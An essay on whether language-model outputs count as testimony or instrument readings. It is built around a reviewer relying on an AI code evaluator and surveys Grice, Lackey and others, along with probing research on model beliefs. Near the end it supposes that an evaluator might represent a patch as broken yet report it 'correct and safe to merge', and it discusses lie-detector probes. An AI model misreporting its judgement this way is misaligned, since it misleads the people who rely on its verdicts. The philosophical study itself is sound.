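# Whether AI outputs are testimony or instrument readings

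## Testimony, assertion and instrument readings

People learn much of what they know from other people, who tell them that a train has left or that a drug is safe, and from devices such as clocks and thermometers. Epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, classify what people say as testimony and what devices show as measurement. The two are usually easy to tell apart, but the output of language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, is harder to classify because a machine produces it in the form of a person's statement. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who believes this output is taking a speaker's word or reading an instrument.

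Suppose a human reviewer has to decide whether to merge a patch (a set of changes to a program's code) into the version that everyone uses. She consults an AI evaluator, an AI system that gives verdicts on other work, such as code, an answer or another model's behaviour, for people who rely on those verdicts. The evaluator returns the sentence "this patch is correct and safe to merge", and she relies on it because she doesn't have time to check the patch. Her belief that the patch is safe is testimony-based if she holds it because a speaker said so, and instrument-based if she holds it because a device gave a certain reading. She may act the same way in both cases, but her belief has different support, which affects what she should have looked into beforehand and whom she can blame if the patch breaks something.

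### Assertion and testimony

Assertion is the speech act of putting a proposition forward as true. Someone who says "if the patch is correct, the tests will pass" utters the words "the patch is correct" without asserting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* traces this distinction between the content of an utterance and its force to the logician Gottlob Frege. The entry also distinguishes the surface properties by which a competent speaker recognises an assertion, such as an indicative sentence, from the deep properties that make it one. The evaluator's sentence plainly has the surface properties. The argument is about the deep ones, and philosophers had not agreed on those even for human speakers. The definition "putting forward as true" does not by itself distinguish assertions from guesses and conjectures, which also put something forward as true, only more weakly.

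Testimony is an assertion offered to others as a source of knowledge. Robin Hill, writing in Communications of the ACM, applies the word to anything one person tells another, in speech or writing, and not only in court. Hill notes that chatbots now deliver truths and falsehoods in the same form.

Definitions of testimony vary in strictness, and the choice between them matters a good deal for machines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out several. C. A. J. Coady's strict definition requires that the statement be evidence for what it states and that the speaker offer it as evidence, that the speaker have the competence, authority or credentials to state it truly, and that the statement bear on an open question and address people who need evidence on it. Critics reply that a man whom everyone knows to be hopelessly unreliable still testifies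 when he claims that people spontaneously combust all the time, even though his claim isn't evidence. Peter Graham's version avoids this problem because it depends only on what the speaker intends and believes about his own credentials and the audience's needs. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, in which a speaker reasonably intends to convey information through the content of a communication, from hearer testimony, in which a hearer reasonably takes the communication as conveying information, whatever the speaker meant.

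These definitions classify the patch verdict differently. Graham's excludes the evaluator unless it has intentions and beliefs. Lackey's hearer testimony seems much more likely to include the verdict, because the reviewer may well be reasonable in taking the sentence as information about the patch, though Lackey herself reserves testimony for persons. A definition that doesn't require an offer, or an intention on the speaker's part, easily admits machines. So the claim that AI outputs "are testimony" tells readers very little unless they know which definition is meant.

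Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, argues that testimony does not require assertion. He imagines a speaker with such high standards that her speculations are more reliable than most people's assertions. A hearer who knows her record believes something because she speculated that it was so. Goldberg counts this as testimony, though he reserves "testifying" for the narrower case in which the speaker aims to offer it. He does not count it as testimony when an onlooker sees someone carrying an umbrella and concludes that it is raining, because that belief does not rest on how anyone put things in words. The reviewer's belief does, but Goldberg adds that the further a speech act falls short of assertion, or the less sure the hearer is of its force, the more the hearer must do to justify the belief. A reviewer who cannot tell whether the evaluator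 asserts anything therefore has more to justify.

### What a reading is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes instrument readings from measurement outcomes. People blur the two when they say that a thermometer "says" it is 20 degrees. A reading, or indication, is a property of the instrument in its final state after the measurement, such as digits on a display or bits in a memory. An outcome is a claim to knowledge about the object being measured, usually with a unit and an estimate of uncertainty, such as that the object's mass is 20±1 grams with a probability of 68%. Inferring the outcome from the reading requires assumptions about the object, the instrument, the surroundings and the calibration, which is the comparison of a source's outputs with known correct values to learn its error. For example, a measuring rod lengthens in the heat, so a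 careful user corrects for temperature. Two people who model the process differently can infer different outcomes from the same readings.

On the instrument view, the words "correct and safe to merge" are a state of the evaluator's display. The reviewer has to infer from them that the patch is in fact correct, and a metrologist would want an error rate for that inference. The evaluator can mislead more easily than a thermometer. A column of mercury does not look like a conclusion about a child's health, but the evaluator's reading is already worded as a conclusion about the patch, so a hurried reader can skip the inference without noticing.

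We also ask different questions about witnesses and instruments. We want to know whether a witness is honest and was in a position to know. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, points out that we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, illustrate a related contrast, which they credit to Goldberg. When Sam takes his daughter's temperature and the thermometer shows 38.2°C, its makers may stand behind the thermometer in general, but they have given no assurance about this reading, and only Sam answers for what he concludes from it. When Sam asks Penny whether the clinic is open and she says yes, she gives her assurance for that specific claim. Freiman and Miller doubt that this separates people from instruments cleanly, because a human messenger who relays "she's fine" down a street answers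 only for passing the message on accurately. This is a fair objection to using the contrast as a test of what is human, but it does less to show that instruments testify, since one could equally conclude that the messenger was working as an instrument.

### Informants and sources of information

The idea that people can work as instruments is familiar in epistemology. It is usually expressed through Edward Craig's distinction between an informant and a source of information, which Miranda Fricker develops in *Group Testimony?*. Craig asks why human beings would have a concept of knowledge, and imagines a simple community whose members need true beliefs to survive, need to draw on what others have seen, and need to tell good informants from bad ones. A good informant is likely to be right on the matter, is open about it (neither lying nor holding back), and has some feature by which an inquirer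 can recognise both qualities. One example is someone up a tree who can see whether a predator is coming. A source of information is anything one can learn from, such as a clock, a barometer or a tree stump.

A person can be either an informant or a source of information. A doctor who sees a patient's flushed face and concludes that he has a fever is using him as a source of information, much as she would use a thermometer. When he tells her that he has felt hot since Tuesday, he is her informant. Fricker extends the point to speech. In her first example, a friend comes home from a match with a sunburnt nose, and one learns that it was sunny. In a second version, he comes in muttering to himself about the sun cream he forgot. In a third, he says it to a companion, and someone upstairs overhears. The listener in the last two versions learns about the weather from words, and in the third from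 testimony, but the friend is still only a source of information for her, because he has not told *her* anything. So the fact that the reviewer learned something from a sentence does not show that she had an informant.

On Fricker's account, an informant adds a relation between two people. He temporarily takes up the inquirer's question as his own and answers it for her benefit, and she has to recognise that he means to tell her. She can then trust him, whereas she could only rely on a device. Fricker defines trusting people as relying on them to do something competently and for the right sort of reason. Fricker illustrates the difference with an example from Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had overslept, they would have been late and annoyed, but he would not have wronged them. If one of them had asked him the time and he had read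 it off a watch he knew to be faulty without mentioning it, she would have had grounds for resentment. The reviewer whose merged patch turns out to be broken can be annoyed with the evaluator, but it is much less clear whether the evaluator can have let her down in the sense in which Kant could have let his neighbour down.

### What a hearer needs before believing

Epistemologists also disagree about how much a hearer needs before she may believe what a speaker says. Everyone in that debate allows for defeaters, which are information that removes the justification for a belief. A rebutting defeater suggests that the belief is false, as when a colleague runs the patch and it crashes. An undercutting defeater suggests that the source is unreliable here, as when the reviewer learns that the evaluator approves nearly everything in this programming language, which leaves open whether this patch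 is any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* adds that a doubt can defeat a belief either because the hearer has it or because, given her evidence, she ought to have it. Reductionists about testimony hold that even without defeaters, a hearer needs independent positive reasons to believe a speaker. Otherwise, they argue, one could justifiably believe any anonymous blogger. Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is a defeater. They point to the traveller who asks a stranger the way to her hotel, and to small children, who could hardly have checked their parents' record.

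This debate cannot tell us whether the evaluator is a speaker. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) points out that reductionists and anti-reductionists argue about what must be true of hearers, which leaves open what it takes to make an assertion. The debate does affect how much the answer matters. If the reviewer is an anti-reductionist and the verdict is testimony, she may merge the patch without knowing anything about the evaluator's record, provided she is aware of no defeater. If the verdict is a reading, she loses that default. Goldberg, quoted by Freiman and Miller, says that reliance on a thermometer is "only as epistemically good as your own grounds", such as its track record or reasons to trust the manufacturer. A reductionist reviewer would want such grounds in either case, so the classification changes her position far less.

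### Why the case pulls both ways

Language models produce prose that looks like an answer because of how developers train them. Developers first pretrain a model on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text. They then fine-tune it by training it on example dialogues in which good answers follow questions, and by reinforcing outputs that people prefer or, where someone can check them (by running code, for instance), outputs that are accurate.

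The tone of that prose comes partly from fine-tuning. *Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst 2026) traced the source of models' standard denial that they are conscious. The wording was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the small, carefully chosen set of example dialogues used later. A verdict on a patch differs from a model's statements about itself because developers can train and test for accuracy on code. Still, an assured tone can have a similar origin, so the reviewer should not take it as evidence that the patch is sound.

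If a senior colleague had typed the same sentence, it would have been testimony on any definition. The reviewer reads the same words for the same purpose in either case, and can even ask the AI "are you sure about the login code?" and get a relevant answer, which is not possible with a fuel gauge. Freiman and Miller make a similar argument about airport loudspeakers. They ask why a gate announcement that is an assertion when an employee makes it is not one when a computer makes it, since it has the same function, sounds the same to travellers, and they learn from it for the same reason.

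The opposing view, which Freiman and Miller call the standard view, is that only humans testify. Elizabeth Fricker, whom they quote, observes that nobody counts thermometers, fuel gauges or tree rings as testifying, and she calls automated announcements "fake testimony". She grants that a traveller who discovers that a machine made the announcement has no less reason to believe it, because it still relays what is known. Somebody at the airline settled the gate, and the loudspeaker passes that information on. But perhaps nobody knew that the patch was correct before the evaluator returned its verdict, in which case the evaluator had no existing knowledge to relay. The loudspeaker argument therefore supports the testimony view of AI evaluators less than it first appears to.

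According to *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a model trained on human writing inherits the artifacts of testimonial practice but not the standing of a testifier, because no speaker in the current exchange assumes responsibility. Anyone who thinks testimony does not require responsibility will reject this argument, so it mostly restates the disagreement.

### What the output is, and how to treat it

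Part of the disagreement comes from mixing up three questions: what an AI output is (an assertion, a reading or something else), how people treat it, and how they should treat it.

Petruzella notes that users challenge chatbots, accept their corrections as corrections, hold them to standards of consistency and get frustrated when they are evasive, and that nobody treats a thermometer this way. His evidence is introspection, product design and everyday observation, and he does not present it as formal social science. He also allows that specialists may treat every output as data to verify, and a code reviewer could well do so. But how people treat an output does not show what it is. Freiman and Miller mention an eighty-six-year-old woman who put "please" and "thank you" in her Google searches because she wrongly assumed that someone at the company's headquarters handled them.

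The practice also doesn't settle what people ought to do. Petruzella argues that people who rely on AI outputs in forming beliefs have already granted them some standing, and should evaluate them consistently across subjects, including outputs about the models' own inner states. But people also rely on thermometers in forming beliefs, so reliance isn't enough to support the argument, which depends mostly on the habits of challenge and correction. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech, separates the questions more deliberately. It recommends treating AI, when appropriate, as if it were a human testifier in order to answer questions about its place in social epistemology. A reviewer could accept that recommendation and still think the verdict on her patch is an instrument reading. She could also think the verdict is testimony and refuse to act on it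 until she sees the evaluator's error rate.

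## Whether testifying requires a speaker's intention

One argument against AI testimony turns on what a speaker has to intend:

1. To testify that something is so, a speaker must intend an audience to believe it, partly because the audience recognises that intention.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. Therefore their outputs are not testimony.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to call the evaluator's verdict testimony has to reject one of its premises. If both premises are true, "this patch is correct and safe to merge" is not testimony, no matter how often the evaluator is right, because nobody intended the reviewer to believe it.

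### Grice on meaning

The first premise comes from Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957), which separates natural from non-natural meaning. Spots on a child's skin mean measles in the natural sense. Nobody means anything by the spots, and if the child does not have measles, they didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full in the non-natural sense. The conductor meant something by them, and they still mean "the bus is full" even if he is mistaken and there are seats left.

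Grice then argued that a speaker means something in the second way when he intends an audience to form a belief by recognising that he intends them to form it. Trying to make someone believe something is not enough. A man who leaves another man's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to draw a conclusion, but he doesn't tell the detective anything. Grice also compared showing a husband a photograph of his wife with another man and drawing him a picture of the same scene. The photograph would make the husband suspicious even if he came across it by accident. The drawing would do so only if he took it as an attempt to inform him and not as a doodle.

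If the reviewer trusts the verdict because earlier verdicts matched what happened when people ran the code, she is treating it like the photograph, and it doesn't matter whether anyone meant to inform her. If she trusts it because she thinks someone is telling her something, she is treating it like the drawing, and her trust depends on an intention that may not exist.

Grice's definition covers requests and gestures as well as statements, so a premise about testimony requires a further step. Austin (2020), in *A Gricean Account of Assertion*, takes that step by starting from the least disputed case of assertion and using Grice's framework to explain how it transmits knowledge from speaker to hearer. Austin proposes that philosophers use the word "assertion" this way, and grants that the account may look too narrow beside the borderline cases in the literature. Machine output is very different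 from the least disputed case, so a definition built from that case will probably exclude it, but partly because of the choice of starting case.

Two papers also question whether Grice's distinction suits machines. *Natural Meaning for Natural Language* argues that instruments which display information in words blur the line between natural signs and language. The words "low fuel" on a dashboard are like the measles spots in that the state of the tank causes them to appear, and like the bus bell in that they are conventional symbols and can be wrong. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (2025) objects that if the norm for model outputs is the probability of words rather than truth, any theory of communication that relies on truth, as Grice's does, introduces a methodological bias. The premise is questionable, though, because developers can also train a code evaluator for accuracy, and its users certainly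 hold it to a standard of truth.

### The loudspeaker and the teacher

Freiman and Miller's airport loudspeaker example looks like a direct counterexample to the first premise, that testifying requires a speaker's intention. If a gate announcement is testimony whether an employee or a computer makes it, then words can be testimony even when whatever produces them has no intention.

A defender of the premise can look for an earlier intention. Grice considered a similar case. He was inclined to say that a traffic light's change to red meant that the traffic was to stop, although it would be odd to say that somebody at the local authority meant this by that particular change. He still thought the meaning referred in some way to somebody's intentions. The airport computer fits this description well, because someone at the airline decided in advance which announcement should play when a gate changes.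 So the loudspeaker example shows at most that a new intention isn't needed for each announcement.

An evaluator that can only print "approve" or "reject" also fits the traffic-light model, since its developers can decide beforehand what each word means. The traffic-light model fits much less well when the evaluator writes a paragraph about a flaw in the login code, because no developer planned that paragraph or had any view about the patch.

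*Learning from Words*, Philosophy Now's review of Jennifer Lackey's book of the same name, explains that Lackey rejects the "belief view" of testimony, on which hearers learn from a speaker's beliefs and words are only the means of expressing them. On her "statement view", a hearer forms a belief by understanding and accepting the speaker's words. Her example is Stella, a devout Christian who does not believe the theory of evolution but teaches it accurately because she thinks that is her duty as a teacher. Stella's pupils believe what she says, and Lackey argues that they come to know it.

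Stella's case is good evidence that a testifier need not believe what she says. It is weaker evidence about intention, because she may well intend her pupils to believe the lesson even though she doesn't believe it herself. To test the premise, suppose instead that Stella hopes her pupils will memorise the theory for the exam and go on believing in creation. If they believe her anyway, they seem to learn just as much, even though she didn't intend them to believe her. A defender of the premise can reply that this Stella is reciting a textbook and that the scientists behind it are the real testifiers. That reply is fairly plausible for a school lesson, but it is harder to apply to a patch that nobody had checked.

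### Wider definitions of testimony

These cases motivate definitions based more on the words and the hearer than on the speaker's mind. Zimmerman (2008), in *Learning from Words*, another review of Lackey's book, summarises the conditions under which Lackey thinks a non-believer's testimony can give knowledge. The testimony must be reliable, safe (it could not easily have been false) and sensitive (the speaker would not have given it if it had been false), and the hearer must not have been right by a fluke. A code evaluator could in principle meet all of these. But they are conditions for learning from testimony, and nearly the same ones could apply to a thermometer, so meeting them doesn't make a source a testifier. Lackey, as noted above, restricts testimony to persons.

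The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* uses the rough formula that one party tells another that something is so, and it aims to cover all testimony, not only human testimony. Some philosophers think hearers should be more careful with testimony than with perception because people can lie. The entry replies that a testifier could, at least conceptually, be a reliable robot without any freedom to deceive. This separates testimony from free choice, but the formula still requires telling, and Grice's followers dispute whether a machine can tell anyone anything.

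A more moderate revision still requires a speaker, but not a private intention. Vesga (2023), in *Communicating Testimonial Commitment*, argues that the shared goals of a conversation fix what a speaker testifies to. María and Gabriel are planning a barbecue and need only charcoal. Gabriel offers to go out for it, and María says, "There is a store down the road." This commits her to the store being open and selling charcoal, so if it is closed, she can't fairly protest that she never said it was open. If two friends were still arguing about whether to have a barbecue or an indoor party, the same sentence would not commit the speaker to the store selling charcoal. Gabriel can work out María's commitment from what they both know, without knowing what she privately intended.

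The reviewer interprets the evaluator in much the same way. If she asks whether she can merge the patch and it returns "all tests pass", she will naturally take that as a yes. But in Vesga's account, two agents share a goal only when they are mutually committed to bringing it about. The account doesn't require a machine to have private intentions, but it does require a commitment, which may be no easier for a machine to have.

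### Whether the outputs mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) make a much stronger claim in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that what words literally mean on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models lack the intentions required. If they are right, the evaluator has said nothing about the patch, true or false.

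Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the sentence "A bat is stuck in the window." Sita says it because she thinks she has seen the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally takes her to be talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye judge that what she said is still false, so her intention outweighs the obvious interpretation. They find that the truth of "Malik is quite tall" also depends on the speaker's intention. If Malik is a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, the sentence is true if the speaker is comparing him with boys his age and false if she is comparing him with people in general. Even a word with one dictionary meaning has it only under some community's conventions, and the speaker's intention selects the conventions. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and footwear in Canadian English. A speaker still can't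 make a word mean whatever she likes. In the patch verdict, "safe" could likewise mean free of security holes or unlikely to break anything else, and on this view no fact settles which.

The intentions need not be conscious. Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only implicit attitudes, which a speaker may be unable to put into words. If Sita's concept of the animal leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends to speak of the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have nothing similar. A model first splits text into tokens, which are chosen for efficient processing and are often not whole words. It then converts each token into a vector, or list of numbers. "Bat" gets the same vector whether the text is about caves or cricket. Developers train the model to predict tokens, so any implicit intention it had would be to predict the next one.

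Other philosophers reply that models inherit meaning by deference, as people often do. In an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. She had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, since Gödel proved incompleteness. She has still said something about Peano, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Models also get their words from people who use those words to refer to things, so perhaps the models' words refer too.

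The answer draws on Saul Kripke, who held that a person borrows a name only if she intends to use it as others do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this point. They say the intention would have to be very slight, a general intention to belong to a linguistic community, and they see no clear argument that models can't have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that a general intention would not settle which kind of bat a sentence is about, and that models lack implicit intentions in any case.

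Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever avoid relying on intentions by proposing that a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information a system associates with it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that if a famous boxer is the dominant source of a model's vector for "Muhammad", a chatbot giving some other Muhammad his credit score would be referring to the boxer. They add that most effects don't represent their causes, so a causal link alone doesn't give a vector any content.

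They accept that people learn from model outputs, and compare this to reading an ant's trail in the sand. If the trail happens to spell out the sentence about the bat, a passer-by will read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it. They call what she reads into it "ersatz meaning". Readers choose the interpretation most likely to teach them something, so when a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with "bat", they think of the animal. This habit is risky for the reviewer. If she decides what "safe" means only after seeing how the patch behaves, she can always find a sense in which the evaluator was right. To measure the evaluator's error rate, she would have to fix one interpretation beforehand.

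The ant comparison also seems too strong for an evaluator trained on code. Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a community whose language has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of its texts were the same as those of English texts, they argue, a model trained on them would end up with the same internal numbers and the same outputs, so its outputs are not sensitive to meaning. This argument holds for a model trained only to predict text. But if developers also reward the output "correct" when the code passes its tests, meaning affects the training. In a community where "correct" meant "broken", developers would reward it when the code failed, and training would produce a different model. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that the model is still responding to a stand-in for meaning, the reward, but an ant's trail has no connection to bats even that close.

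### Functional accounts of intention

A functional account identifies an intention by what it does, which is roughly to steer behaviour towards some result and change that behaviour when the first attempt fails. On this account, knowing that a model is a machine or that it predicts tokens is therefore not enough to tell whether it has intentions. Grice didn't want to fill conversation with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences", and allowed that speakers often mean things without any conscious plan.

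Hattiangadi and Schoubye define implicit intentions functionally, as connections from internal representations to behaviour. Their second premise therefore depends on how models work inside, and their argument about "bat" gives an incomplete account of this. A model starts with the same vector for "bat" in every sentence, but each layer then adds information from the surrounding words, so the vectors that lead to the output differ between a text about caves and a text about cricket. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still say that these later vectors are open to many interpretations, but they would then need to explain why patterns of activity in Sita's brain are not. The most likely explanation is that she has seen bats.

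There is also some evidence against their claim that information about communicative function disappears when a model encodes text. *They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect what the sender of a message wanted. For example, someone who shares a finished project may want recognition or an evaluation. The probes could distinguish the two in six models from four families, including versions that had not yet been fine-tuned. Three of the six still tended by default to respond to the surface of the message, for instance by criticising the code of someone who wanted recognition. So the information survives encoding, although models don't always act on it. However, Kwon's result is about the user's intention, and representing someone else's intention is different from having one.

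Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that a model could intend only to predict tokens, but here they confuse how a system acquired its states with what the states are for. Evolution favoured ancestors who reproduced, yet people intend many things besides reproducing. Training might likewise produce internal states directed at something other than the training objective. This is only a possibility, and a functionalist needs evidence that it has happened.

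To meet Grice's definition, the evaluator would need a state aimed at getting the reviewer to believe something, and to believe it because she recognises that aim. An evaluator that rewrites its explanation when she misreads it, and leaves out what she already knows, comes closer to this than one that prints a fixed verdict. But an evaluator trained to produce text that people rate highly might behave the same way without representing her beliefs. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to find the state and show that changing it changes what the model writes to her. Functional accounts therefore leave the second premise unproven, but they don't show that it is false.

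### Almotahari's argument from respect

Mahrad Almotahari, in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that arguments from the concept of intention settle at most a dispute about words. An enthusiast can grant that models have no intentions, call their outputs "quasi-assertions", and maintain that people learn from them just as they do from assertions. Perhaps, the enthusiast can say, all that matters is that some information inside the speaker reliably causes the sentence. Almotahari therefore argues that people learn from assertions in a way they can't learn from models' outputs.

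Almotahari begins with Grice's later work, in which conversation is a joint activity and each party contributes what its accepted purpose requires. He holds that speaking cooperatively takes "discursive respect", a disposition to give the other person's conversational goal its proper weight in deciding what to say, and to act accordingly. He argues that this respect must be reciprocated. When a joint activity depends on cooperation, someone who benefits from the other party's respect and doesn't return it is free riding. If I ask a lost-looking stranger at a station whether he needs help, and when he starts to explain I tell him I was only curious, I have let him down.

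Almotahari argues that a language model is not a cooperative speaker because it has no discursive respect for its users. If it had, they would owe it the same in return. But someone who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is responding owes it nothing, whereas someone who walks off while a person is in the middle of a sentence owes that person an explanation or an apology. Almotahari uses "assertion" in a technical sense, for speech that draws on the ability to transmit knowledge through cooperation, as the best cases do. Since models can't cooperate, he concludes that they can't assert. He suggests that people learn from them more as they might learn from the signals of macaques.

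This lets him answer the loudspeaker case. If the computer is a present-day language model, travellers don't learn from it the way they learn from an employee, because only the employee is cooperating with them. He makes an exception for an employee who does the task mindlessly. This exception seems to me to damage his argument more than he allows, because travellers find the right gate just as well when a bored employee reads from a script.

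Almotahari responds to several objections. Small children and some disabled people can't return discursive respect, but he says that others manage conversations with them more than they cooperate in them, and that children's statements are assertions only in the everyday sense. He compares users who feel they should be polite to chatbots to players who dislike hurting a virtual dog, although they know it isn't a dog. He also rejects the proposal that models have "quasi-respect", arguing that anything playing the same role as respect would create the same obligation, and that people plainly have no such obligation to models.

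Almotahari's argument is weak where it links having respect to deserving it. He suggests that people owe nothing to a chatbot because it can't suffer the harm of being slighted. But a system might give a user's goal its proper weight and still be incapable of suffering. Closing the tab would then hurt nobody, but the system might still have been cooperating. Almotahari could insist that discursive respect includes the power to create obligations, but that definition would already contain much of his conclusion. He also concedes that people can, perhaps often, gain knowledge from uncooperative speakers when they have independent evidence of reliability. A reviewer with a record of the evaluator's past verdicts would have such evidence.

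### Text without a thinker

TsviBT raises the same concern outside academic philosophy in the LessWrong post *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), arguing that a reader has reason to care about the thinking behind a text as well as the text itself. Two people might publish identical texts after thinking in different ways, and it would still matter to a reader which of them wrote the one she is reading. She may want to ask follow-up questions, see whether the author changes his mind, and keep track of how often he is right. TsviBT argues that model text has no such thinking behind it and describes a sentence from a model as "said by no one, to no one, for no reason". TsviBT advises against sharing such text as though a person had written it.

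A materialist, who holds that minds are physical processes, will object that this assumes what it needs to prove. A neural network is also a physical process, and if thought consists in the right kind of computation, anyone who denies that the network thinks has to say which computation it lacks. Commenters on the post made similar objections. One said that simply interacting with models contradicts the claim that no mental states lie behind their words, and another pointed out that a model given a hard research task had laid out its work and corrected itself as it went.

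In reply, TsviBT narrowed the claim. Models may well have the states needed for grammar or for facts such as the capital of Iraq, but on this view they lack the deeper processes that generate concepts, which matter for novel science. This position is easier to defend, but it gives less support to the title. A verdict on a patch doesn't usually require a new concept, and a human colleague who checked the code by routine methods would still be testifying.

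Another commenter showed that the author matters more for some texts than for others. A 2,000-digit number that disproves the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in arithmetic, would be just as valuable if a model had produced it, because anyone could check it. A collection of Vietnam veterans' stories would lose all its value if a model had made them up. The patch verdict falls between the two, since someone could check it but the reviewer won't.

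### The version that survives

The argument from intention holds up best as a claim about telling. On Grice's account, the reviewer can treat the evaluator's intention to inform her as a reason to believe that the patch is sound only if the evaluator intends her to believe it. Neither Kwon's probes nor fluent conversation shows that it has this intention. The second premise should therefore be that nobody has yet shown that models have the required intentions, which is weaker than the claim that they can't have them. With that change, the conclusion is that the reviewer isn't entitled to treat the verdict as someone telling her something.

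This conclusion matters most to an anti-reductionist who trusts speakers by default on the ground that they are telling her things, because on present evidence she can't extend that trust to the evaluator. It has no force against someone who defines testimony without requiring an intention. It also has little force against assurance theorists, who care less about what a speaker intends than about whether the speaker takes responsibility for what the hearer comes to believe.

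## Whether language models have beliefs their statements could express

A witness is sincere when she believes what she says, so the reviewer can ask whether the evaluator was honest about her patch only if it believes something about the patch. Lackey's example of the creationist biology teacher suggests that people can learn from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says, so a lack of belief would not make the verdict worthless. The reviewer would only have to worry about its accuracy. If the evaluator does have beliefs, she also has to worry that it could represent the patch as broken and still return "correct and safe to merge".

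### What would count as a belief

Training a model to predict text doesn't rule out its having beliefs or intentions. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that tracking what is true may be a good way to predict text. They treat the question as open, and accept that if no internal state meets their criteria for belief, it probably isn't useful to say that models have beliefs.

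Researchers can often infer people's beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather have a dollar if it rains than if it snows thinks rain is more likely. This doesn't work with a language model, which can't collect the dollar and may not care about money. But researchers can see every number inside a model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking among them for something that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to produce its output.

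Researchers usually look for beliefs in a language model with a probe, the kind of small classifier that Kwon used to detect what users wanted. They run true sentences, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and false ones, such as "Penguins can fly", through the model and record its activations, the lists of numbers it computes at some layer. They then train the probe to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only the activations. Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate this with a toy model that has just two numbers per sentence, so each sentence can be plotted as a point on paper. If the true sentences lie towards one side and the false ones towards the other, an arrow between the groups gives a "direction of truth", and the probe can classify a new sentence by its position along the arrow. Real activations have thousands of numbers, and such an arrow may not exist.

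A probe can separate true sentences from false ones even if what it detects is not a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose four criteria for counting a representation as a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

The first is accuracy. The beliefs that the probe decodes should mostly be true on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because otherwise they would not help explain why the model performs well. Researchers can only test this on settled facts, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2025), a companion paper, evaluated two earlier probing methods, including one from Azaria and Mitchell that used sentences without negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the accuracy of Azaria and Mitchell's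 probes on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly the same as guessing, so the probes had not been detecting truth.

Coherence means that the decoded beliefs are consistent with each other and don't change when someone rephrases a sentence. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent believer is sure that the number is either even or odd. Coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs, because other properties of a sentence, such as being what most Westerners believe, can satisfy it about as well.

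Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If a probe works for cities but fails for code, the reviewer can't learn anything about her patch from it. Herrmann and Levinstein include this criterion partly for practical reasons. A model might track truth differently for each subject. It would then have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would have no systematic way to read them.

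The last criterion is use, meaning that the model draws on the representation when it produces its output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It recommends the umbrella, but switches to the newspaper after researchers push its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. The switch would be evidence that the model had been using the representation. But how a system acts on a belief also depends on its aims. True beliefs also help a system that aims to deceive, so evidence of use can't show that an evaluator is honest.

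### Probing and steering

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. They trained probes on the residual stream, the list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that move information from one word to another. In large models, the probes distinguished truth from falsehood well. Steering, or shifting the activations along a direction found by a probe, reliably changed the models' behaviour. Probes trained on varied data also found directions that held across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Results were particularly encouraging for single heads. Mendozza and Søgaard argue that the results support attributing beliefs to models on some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal functionalism.

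This is the most direct evidence that models have something like beliefs, and it partly answers the earlier worry about negations. But moderate coherence is a limitation for a code evaluator, because "correct and safe to merge" combines many smaller claims about what the code does.

Steering also has a problem as a test of whether a model uses a representation. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined how Llama-3.2 estimates the parameters of a bell curve from sample numbers in its prompt. The model's estimates lay along curved surfaces in the space of activations. Ordinary steering, which moves activations in a straight line, took them off those surfaces and had unintended effects. This suggests that when steering changes a model's behaviour, some of the change may be a side effect, although estimating a bell curve is different from judging that a sentence is true.

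### Stated probabilities and decisions

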